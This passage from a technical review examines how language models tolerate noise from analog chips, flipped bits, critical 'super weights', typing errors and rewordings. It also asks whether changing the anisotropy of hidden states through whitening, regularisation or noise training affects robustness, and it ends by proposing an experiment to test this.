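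To make a model robust to the noise in analog chips, Büchel and colleagues had it generate 20 billion tokens of text, then trained a copy to match its output probabilities. During training, they added Gaussian noise to the copy's weights and clipped the largest ones. Clipping helped more than the noise did. A chip's range of conductances has to cover the largest weight, so a few large weights push all the others towards low conductances, where the noise is worst relative to the signal. Outliers cause the same kind of problem in rounding.

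*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) handles activation outliers much as LLM.int8() does. During fine-tuning on an analog chip, its method sends persistent outlier coordinates through a protected path and the rest through the noisy one.

How a model generates text also affects its tolerance to noise. When noise makes an ordinary language model choose a wrong token, everything it writes afterwards depends on that token. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, tested diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and refine it over several rounds. On a cluster of 16 analog chips, these models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as ordinary ones. Control experiments supported the explanation that diffusion models commit to each token later, and ruled out the explanation that the noise averages out over the rounds. The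 geometry of hidden states can't prevent the damage from a wrong token, because that token changes the text the model reads next.

### Flipped bits

The damage from a flipped bit depends mostly on which bit it is. The common 16-bit format, float16, has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. Flipping the lowest digit bit of 0.2 changes it by about 0.0001, while flipping the top exponent bit multiplies it by 65,536, to about 13,100. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format with more exponent bits, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.2 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸.

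In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit per run in three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on 13 tasks. Average accuracy across the models never fell by more than about 5 points.

This average combines a few very harmful flips with many that do much less damage. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Phi-3.5-mini scored 84.0 per cent without faults. A flip in the top exponent bit of an activation reduced this to 62.8 per cent, while a flip in any other position left it at 80.5 per cent or higher. If only the top exponent bit mattered, random flips would hit it one time in 16 and lower the score by 1.3 points on average, which matches the measured average loss from random flips at the same stage.

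Unlike isotropic noise, a flip of this kind puts one very large value on a single axis. Normalisation then shrinks every other entry, as it does when a hidden state contains a massive activation.

Faults in the last three or four layers did more harm than faults in earlier layers. Within the last layer, the MLP's output was the most vulnerable part. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the MLP's output matrix, which compresses many neurons into fewer coordinates and so concentrates errors. The output's position at the end of the last layer may be enough to explain the result, because only a normalisation step can dampen an error there before it reaches the logits.

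Faults can do less damage when they hit unused parts of a model. When Huang and colleagues flipped bits in stored weights, a mixture-of-experts version of Phi lost 0.7 points on science questions, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary version. Many of the flips hit experts that weren't running. This resembles the argument that unused directions protect a model from noise. The router that selects the experts is very sensitive to faults, but it contains less than 0.1 per cent of the weights.

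### Critical weights

Even many random bit flips usually do little harm, but occasionally the model collapses. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped each bit of the 8-bit weights in OPT-125M, a small language model, with a probability of 0.0003, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. Most of the 500 trials left perplexity close to normal, but in 26 it rose above 100. In some of these collapses, a single flipped bit was enough to reproduce severe damage.

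If every collapse came from one critical bit, a rate of 26 in 500 would imply about 180 such bits among nearly 700 million. The paper proposes rotation as a defence, which is plausible because the effect of an error in a weight is proportional to the size of the input entry that the weight multiplies. An outlier entry can make an error in one weight hundreds of times as harmful as the same error in another, and rotation reduces this difference by making the entries more equal.

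Certain critical weights in the MLP's output matrices, called "super weights", produce the massive activations. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports the effect of setting them to zero in several models. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold and accuracy fell from 60.7 to 27.0 per cent, close to random guessing. The same weights matter for almost any text. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 samples.

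In five other models, zeroing the largest weights had no measurable effect, and Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. But in these models, unlike in the first group, they chose weights by size alone, without checking which ones produced large activations. The result shows that a large weight needn't be critical, but these models may still have critical weights that weren't zeroed.

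### Typing errors

If someone types "captial" for "capital", the word may split into several unfamiliar tokens, and attention carries their effects to later positions. The disturbance at a later position is the difference between two hidden states the model actually produces, one with the typo and one without.

If the hidden states with and without a typing error were independent draws from a distribution with covariance S, their difference would have covariance 2S, so it would vary most in the directions in which hidden states vary most. In practice, the two states are closely related, so their difference is shorter, but it still consists of what the attention and MLP blocks added to the residual stream. Lee and Heimersheim found that in GPT-2 small, perturbations that follow the covariance of real hidden states changed the output more than isotropic perturbations of the same length.

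*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) introduces MulTypo, an algorithm that generates realistic typing errors based on each language's keyboard layout. The errors consistently lowered performance, particularly on tasks that required reasoning or free-form answers. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't help either, although it did help against flipped bits in experiments by Huang and colleagues. There, going from no examples to ten raised Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on science questions under faults from 78.5 to 81.8 per cent, while its accuracy without faults stayed fairly stable.

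*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) extends such tests to Japanese, which people type using software that converts their input into characters. It also cites an earlier finding by Gan et al. that a few typing errors can substantially reduce a model's performance on reasoning tasks.

### Which rewordings change the answer

Most rewordings don't change a model's answer. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, took 500 multiple-choice questions in six reworded versions each, for example with an irrelevant remark added or the sentence restructured. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly in the original wording, and predicted which rewordings would cause an error from three measurements:

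- The answer margin is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer, for the original wording.
- The displacement is the distance between the hidden states for the two wordings, at the last token of the prompt and a chosen layer.
- The growth is the factor by which this distance changes between that layer and a later one. In Qwen3-32B the two layers were 52 and 54 of 64, and in Gemma 4 31B they were 38 and 45 of 60.

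They measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The test used questions and kinds of rewording that were not in the predictor's training data.

| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings tested | 2,394 | 2,568 |
| Rewordings that caused an error | 193 | 185 |
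| AUROC, margin alone | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| AUROC, all three measurements | 0.953 | 0.910 |

The risk of failure depends largely on the margin, since a model that barely prefers the right answer can easily switch to a wrong one. But displacement and growth also matter. When Hu and colleagues compared failed and successful rewordings of the same question in Qwen, displacement and growth together ranked the failed rewording as riskier in 81 per cent of pairs.

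The scores may be slightly too high, because the layers were chosen using the same questions. On reworded questions from ReClor, a reading test, the Qwen predictor scored 0.926, compared with 0.956 for the margin alone, although only 15 of those rewordings caused an error.

A prediction based on derivatives did much worse. Hu and colleagues multiplied the displacement halfway through Qwen by the gradient of the answer margin, which gave an AUROC of 0.683. The displacement from a rewording may be too large for a linear formula to be accurate at that depth, and the formula also leaves out changes at earlier tokens.

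The direction of a change to the hidden state mattered far more than its length. For 72 rewordings that had caused an error in Qwen, Hu and colleagues moved the hidden state at layer 54 halfway back towards the state for the original wording. This raised the margin by 2.15 on average and corrected 51.4 per cent of the errors. Random changes of the same length shifted the margin by 0.01 on average and corrected 2.8 per cent. The average shift would be near zero even if random changes had strong effects, because the helpful and harmful ones would cancel out. The low correction rate is better evidence that they had little effect, since large random shifts in the margin would have corrected more answers by chance.

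In a test on 250 new ReClor questions, Hu and colleagues changed only the output of the attention block in layer 54, at the last token. They added the difference between its output for the original wording and its output for the reworded one, which repaired 13 of 27 errors. Adding random vectors of the same length instead, four for each error, repaired none in 108 attempts.

The correction is not a practical defence, because it requires the original wording. It also had no clear benefit when averaged over all the rewordings, most of which had caused no error. This may be because some rewordings increase the margin, and in an earlier experiment the same kind of correction tended to undo that improvement.

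At most a small part of the repairs comes from the added vector promoting the letter of the correct answer. Hu and colleagues tested this by presenting the options in four orders and applying corrections from other questions with the same correct letter. Those corrections repaired 10 of 148 cases, while each question's own correction repaired 16 of 37.

In the same experiment, these errors depended on the exact prompt. Of the 32 rewordings that caused an error in at least one order, 28 did so in only one order and none did so in all four.

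## Whether changing the geometry changes robustness

Models that differ in anisotropy usually differ in other ways too, so a correlation between anisotropy and robustness is weak evidence that one causes the other. For example, *Is isotropy a good proxy for generalization in time series forecasting* (Shelim, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five transformer-based models on 22 numerical datasets and found that forecasts were better when hidden states were more isotropic. But isotropy also varied with the noise in the data and the length of the context, both of which can affect forecasts directly.

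Text has similar confounders. *Is anisotropy really the cause of BERT embeddings not being semantic?* (2022) finds that word frequency, punctuation, capital letters and how words are split into pieces affect both anisotropy and how well distances between vectors reflect meaning. Zang and colleagues compared 18 language models and found that flattening the covariance spectrum raised the rank correlation between a measure of compression and ability from 0.45 to 0.97. However, they flattened the spectrum only when calculating the measure and did not change the models.

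Experiments that change a model's geometry are more informative, but their results depend on what researchers measure. Most experiments on isotropy measured task accuracy (how often a model is right on ordinary inputs) or similarity quality (how well the distances between vectors match human judgements), rather than robustness (how little performance falls when noise is present).

### Removing the dominant directions

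The simplest way to make vectors more isotropic is to subtract their mean and delete their top principal components. For a centred vector h and a top component u of length 1, the new vector is h − (u · h)u. Mu and Viswanath introduced this method for word vectors and found that it improved scores on word-similarity tests.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared cosine similarity with other measures on sentence vectors from 19 models. In nine of these models, a single coordinate held more than 1 per cent of the variance. On these nine anisotropic models, the best alternative measure, usually one that compares the rank order of the entries, agreed with the labels better than cosine similarity did, by 0.055 in rank correlation. On the other ten, the average gain was only 0.001. Removing the top directions made up most of cosine similarity's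 shortfall on the anisotropic models and changed its results little on the others.

This is good evidence that dominant directions distort cosine similarity, although Parupudi notes that removing them also deletes whatever else they contain. But it doesn't test robustness, because the directions are removed after the model has finished computing.

Removing a long direction can also increase the noise relative to the variance that remains. Cloud B, from the earlier example, has a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along each of the other 99. Noise with a variance of 0.25 in every direction amounts to 13 per cent of the cloud's total variance. Without the long direction, it amounts to 25 per cent, because the removal discards half of the cloud's variance but only a hundredth of the noise. This increase is harmful only if the long direction held something useful.

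*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) aims to improve robustness by removing principal components separately for each input. It attributes the resulting resistance to adversarial text to greater isotropy. However, the method raised the average similarity within sentences from 0.592 to 0.895, which suggests a narrower cone. The paper also observes that the method brings the vectors of original and altered sentences closer together, which is a simpler explanation for the robustness.

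### Whitening

Whitening makes a set of vectors perfectly isotropic. It subtracts the mean μ and multiplies by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix S:

z = S^(−1/2) (h − μ)

This divides each principal component by its standard deviation, so every direction ends up with a variance of 1.

Whitening a model's final hidden state need not change its robustness to noise in earlier layers. Suppose we whiten the normalised final state, multiply the unembedding matrix by S^(1/2), and add a constant to the logits to make up for the subtracted mean. Every logit then stays the same, with or without noise in an earlier layer.

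By contrast, isotropic noise of size s added to the whitened vector itself is equivalent to noise with covariance s²S in the original state. Noise of this kind changed GPT-2 small's output more than isotropic noise of the same length did. Whitening therefore removes any protection that came from hidden states varying most in sensitive directions, and any harm that came from their varying least in those directions.

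A small example shows how accuracy and robustness can separate. Two equally common classes of text have their centres at 3 and −3 along one direction, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The total variance is 10 along the direction that separates the classes and 1 along the others. A classifier that checks only the sign along that direction makes the following errors:

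| | Original vectors | Whitened vectors |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Noise of 0.5 in every direction | 0.4% | 5.4% |

Whitening leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the classifier much less robust, because it shrinks the vectors along the direction the classifier uses. Whitening would have improved robustness if the long direction had been irrelevant to the classifier and the noise had grown with the length of the whole vector, as in the earlier example of an outlier coordinate.

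Methods of this kind have done little for task accuracy. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* describes an earlier method, Isotropic Batch Normalization, which whitens BERT's final states but leaves some correlations between coordinates. The method improved BERT only minimally on several language tasks. In a broader test, Ding et al. (2022) found that none of several isotropy methods gave consistent gains across tasks, domains and models (cited in Kudrjashov, Karpik and Klyshinsky, 2025, *Shrink the Longest*).

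### Changing isotropy during fine-tuning

Researchers can also change the geometry by adding a term to the training loss. Gao et al. (2019) proposed cosine regularisation, or CosReg, which penalises a high mean cosine similarity. A model can reduce this penalty by moving the mean of its vectors to the origin, without spreading their variance more evenly.

In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT with CosReg, which shifted the mean of the hidden states, mainly in a single coordinate. On a sentiment task, the last layers still had isotropy scores of only 0.004 to 0.007, which correspond to a participation ratio of about 4 to 6 out of 768. Across nine tasks, CosReg lowered the task score in 20 of the 27 combinations of model and task.

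Kudrjashov and colleagues reduced the concentration of variance. For each class in a batch, their method connects the vectors with the shortest possible tree, selects the tree's longer links, and trains the model to make them more equal in length. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MRPC, a paraphrase test, and CoLA, a grammar test, with five runs of each. The table gives the top component's share of the centred variance and the task score.

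| Model and task | Top share, ordinary | Top share, with penalty | Score, ordinary | Score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MRPC | 73% | 48% | 0.892 | 0.889 |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 83% | 61% | 0.908 | 0.911 |
| BERT, CoLA | 66% | 47% | 0.575 | 0.588 |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 70% | 51% | 0.608 | 0.609 |

Kudrjashov and colleagues changed the geometry substantially, and accuracy hardly changed. Theirs is the most direct manipulation of concentration in recent work, but they didn't test the models under noise, so their results don't show whether changing the geometry changes robustness.

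Rudman and Eickhoff moved isotropy in both directions. Their method, I-STAR, uses the loss

task loss + λ (1 − IsoScore*)

where a positive λ rewards isotropy and a negative λ rewards anisotropy. They calculated the score from the tokens of all layers together.

Models trained with a negative λ scored higher than ordinary fine-tuned models in 21 of the 27 combinations and lower in 5, with an average gain of 0.35 points. Part of this gain may come from tuning, because I-STAR had two settings to adjust that the ordinary models lacked. The trend across values of λ is better evidence, since performance generally fell as isotropy rose. This was clearest in question answering, sentence similarity and one test of logical inference, although ALBERT showed no strong trend on two tasks.

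Pooling the layers makes the result harder to interpret, because the penalty could change the differences between the layers' means without altering how tokens vary within a layer. Rudman and Eickhoff also caution that fine-tuning forces a model to change its representations quickly, so making a pretrained model isotropic may do harm that training an isotropic model from the start would not.

### Isotropy, clusters and content

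A likely reason for the I-STAR result is that a classifier needs its classes to be far apart, and moving them apart adds variance along the direction between them. Kudrjashov and colleagues saw the top component's share grow during ordinary fine-tuning, and attributed this partly to a direction that separated the classes. Rudman and Eickhoff cite a mathematical argument that isotropy and clustering are incompatible goals.

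The conflict can be mild in practice. Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) applied several transformations to text vectors from already trained models and found that anisotropy had only a limited effect on how well the vectors grouped by topic. They didn't retrain the models, so their results don't show whether training for isotropy would have stopped the models from separating the topics.

Isotropy also doesn't ensure that vectors contain anything useful. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) proves that a representation can be perfectly isotropic, and identical for two versions of the same input, while containing no information about the content the model is supposed to recover. For example, if every message came with an unrelated random code and a network kept only the code, its vectors could be isotropic and unaffected by typing errors in the message, but nobody could use them to work out what the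 message was about. A robustness test therefore has to measure performance on a task as well as how much noise changes the vectors.

### An experiment that measured both

In *On the Effect of Isotropy on VAE Representations of Text*, Zhang, Buntine and Shareghi (2022) changed isotropy and measured robustness in the same experiment. They used variational autoencoders built from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, so their results may not carry over to transformers.

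A variational autoencoder compresses a sentence into a short code and rebuilds the sentence from it. For each of the code's 32 coordinates, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance, and the decoder receives a random draw from the distribution they define. The training loss keeps these distributions at a set distance C, measured by KL divergence, from a standard normal distribution. A larger C lets the code hold more information. Zhang and colleagues' only change was to give all 32 coordinates of a code the same variance. With C = 5, this raised the number of coordinates that carried information about DBpedia texts from 4 to 32.

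They then trained a classifier on the mean codes and tested it on sentences with 30 per cent of the words deleted. The fuller results, in an earlier version of the study, *The Neglected Sibling* (Zhang, Buntine and Shareghi, 2021), cover three values of C:

| Accuracy with 30% of words deleted | DBpedia, separate variances | DBpedia, shared variance | Yahoo, separate variances | Yahoo, shared variance |
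|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 5 | 68.8% | 72.5% | 18.5% | 22.3% |
| C = 15 | 76.4% | 83.5% | 24.1% | 34.0% |
| C = 50 | 79.2% | 83.0% | 28.3% | 32.2% |

The shared variance helped in every case. At C = 15, it also raised the isotropy score of the DBpedia codes from 0.62 to 0.77. But the model with a shared variance was already about 4 points more accurate on intact DBpedia sentences at C = 15, so only about 3 points of its 7-point advantage in the table come from extra robustness.

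Isotropy does not easily explain the results for an ordinary autoencoder, which uses no random draws. Its DBpedia codes had an isotropy score of only 0.087, yet its accuracy on the damaged sentences was 83.1 per cent, almost the same as the best variational model's. On Yahoo it reached 30.7 per cent, between the two variational models at C = 15. The low isotropy score may be partly an effect of scale, since the score depends on the length of the code vectors, which an ordinary autoencoder's loss does not limit.

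Sharing the variance also changed the noise the decoder received in training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra active coordinates hold overlapping information, which would help the classifier recover what was lost when words were deleted. If so, the benefit comes from redundancy, and a representation can have a high isotropy score without being redundant.

### Adding noise in training

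Noise training targets robustness directly and may or may not change the geometry. According to Camuto and colleagues' formula, small isotropic noise adds a penalty of about ½s² tr(K) to the loss, which a model could reduce just by becoming less sensitive. The model could also enlarge its hidden states in the directions that later layers use, so that noise of a fixed size has less effect, but this would change the covariance too.

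NEFTune (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made noise a popular addition to fine-tuning. It adds uniform random numbers between −1 and 1 to the token embeddings, multiplied by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens and d is the width of the embeddings. The noise added to each token has a typical length of α/√(3L), or about 0.13 for α = 5 and 500 tokens. In its best-known result, NEFTune raised a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B model's win rate in a test of conversational answers from about 30 to 65 per cent. The test measures the quality of answers to ordinary prompts, not robustness.

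Noise in the weights can also improve accuracy. In *Controlled Randomness Improves the Performance of Transformer Models*, Deußer, Zhao and colleagues (2023) added noise to a model's weights once, before fine-tuning, in proportion to the spread of each weight matrix. The score for extracting facts from financial reports rose from 40.7 to 43.7 per cent when they added noise only to the bias terms. In summarisation, adding noise to the decoder worked best and raised the score from 34.1 to 35.5 per cent. The best place and strength for the noise differed between the tasks, and they measured only task scores.

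*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* introduces a more elaborate method, NoiseFiT, which adds noise to a set number of layers, usually three. It picks the layers with either the highest or the lowest signal-to-noise ratios, which it measures by running the model with and without noise. A layer's signal is the average absolute value of the entries in its clean hidden states, and its noise is the average absolute change in those entries between the two runs.

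The size of the noise in coordinate i is

σ · a · m · exp(−β |h_i − median| / m) · exp(H)

Here σ is the base strength, a is an adjustable scale, m is the median absolute deviation of the state's entries, β sets how quickly noise shrinks for unusual entries, and H is the average entropy of the model's predictions. The noise therefore increases as predictions become more uncertain. Outlier coordinates receive almost no noise, so the noise is anisotropic. With β = 1, an entry ten deviations from the median gets about 0.005 per cent of the noise that an entry at the median gets. In principle, this rewards a model for storing information in its outliers.

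The training loss has three parts:

- Half of the ordinary loss on the clean run.
- Half of the KL divergence between a softened version of the clean predictions and the noisy predictions.
- A tenth of the KL divergence between the predictions of two separate noisy runs.

The last two parts directly reward a model for giving similar predictions under noise. The training set had 832 simple prompts, and training updated only small additions to the query and value matrices, which limits how much the geometry could change.

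For Mistral 7B, the paper reports 20 noisy runs and one run fine-tuned without noise. The averages and counts in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | No noise | Average of noisy runs | Noisy runs with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 30.01 | 29.78 | 3 of 20 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.29 | 28.83 | 7 of 20 |
| Mathematics | 2.97 | 2.78 | 8 of 20 |
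| BBH (varied reasoning) | 44.34 | 44.74 | 16 of 20 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 38.84 | 39.68 | 17 of 20 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 11.46 | 12.66 | 17 of 20 |

The paper highlights a rise on MMLU-Pro from 30.01 to 30.28, but this is the best of the 20 runs, and their average fell. The gains in the last three rows are more consistent, but all 20 runs are compared with the same single run, which may have scored low on those benchmarks by chance. That run also used only the ordinary loss, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of the extra loss terms. The smallest Llama model still solved almost no mathematics problems in the best setting, where its score rose from 0.07 (0.05 in the paper's text) to 0.17 out of 100.

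NoiseFiT's results on false statements are mixed too. Mistral's score rose from 93.3 to 100 per cent on questions about the causes of disease, but fell below the original model's on questions about animals and the subjects of paintings. Grok 3 both wrote the training data and judged the answers.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measures robustness directly. A text-embedding model given input with character noise at a level of 0.1 kept 52 per cent of its performance after ordinary training and 59 per cent after training on text with character errors. The training on character errors slightly reduced performance on clean text, and, when used alone, it did not protect the model against other kinds of noise.

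Continuing to train several language models on noisy text also made them more robust, mostly to character errors. But the variation between models in their responses to this noise rose from 4.9 to about 12 per cent. This is weak evidence against the idea that noise training works by moving all models towards the same geometry, since we might expect that to make their responses more alike.

No published study appears to have measured a change in both the anisotropy of a transformer's hidden states and its robustness to noise after noise training.

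### The missing experiment

Nor does there appear to be an experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varies a transformer's anisotropy, holds the rest of the model as constant as possible, and measures robustness to internal noise. The closest comparison comes from low-precision computing, where rotation reduces the damage from rounding without changing anisotropy at all. The missing experiment would have to do the reverse, and researchers already have most of the tools:

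1. Train copies of one model from the same starting weights on the same data, with a penalty like I-STAR's that pushes anisotropy up in some copies and down in others. Apply it to each layer separately, after centring the states and leaving out the first token.
2. Train control copies with CosReg, which moves the mean but barely affects the spread of variance. These would show how much any extra penalty changes robustness.
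3. Compare copies that predict clean text equally well, so that a difference in accuracy can't pass for a difference in robustness.
4. Measure the covariance S and the sensitivity K at each layer.
5. Add noise of several strengths, both at a fixed size per coordinate and in proportion to the length of the hidden state, and record how much the predictions change.

If more anisotropic copies were more robust to weak noise of a fixed size, even with the same tr(K), the small-noise formula would be missing something, such as thresholds. When noise is proportional to the hidden state's length, anisotropy should help only in copies whose hidden states vary most in sensitive directions.

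Another pair of copies could test whether noise training improves robustness by changing anisotropy. Both would train with noise, but one would also have a penalty that kept its anisotropy at the level of an ordinary model. If both became equally robust, the benefit of noise training would not depend on a change in anisotropy.
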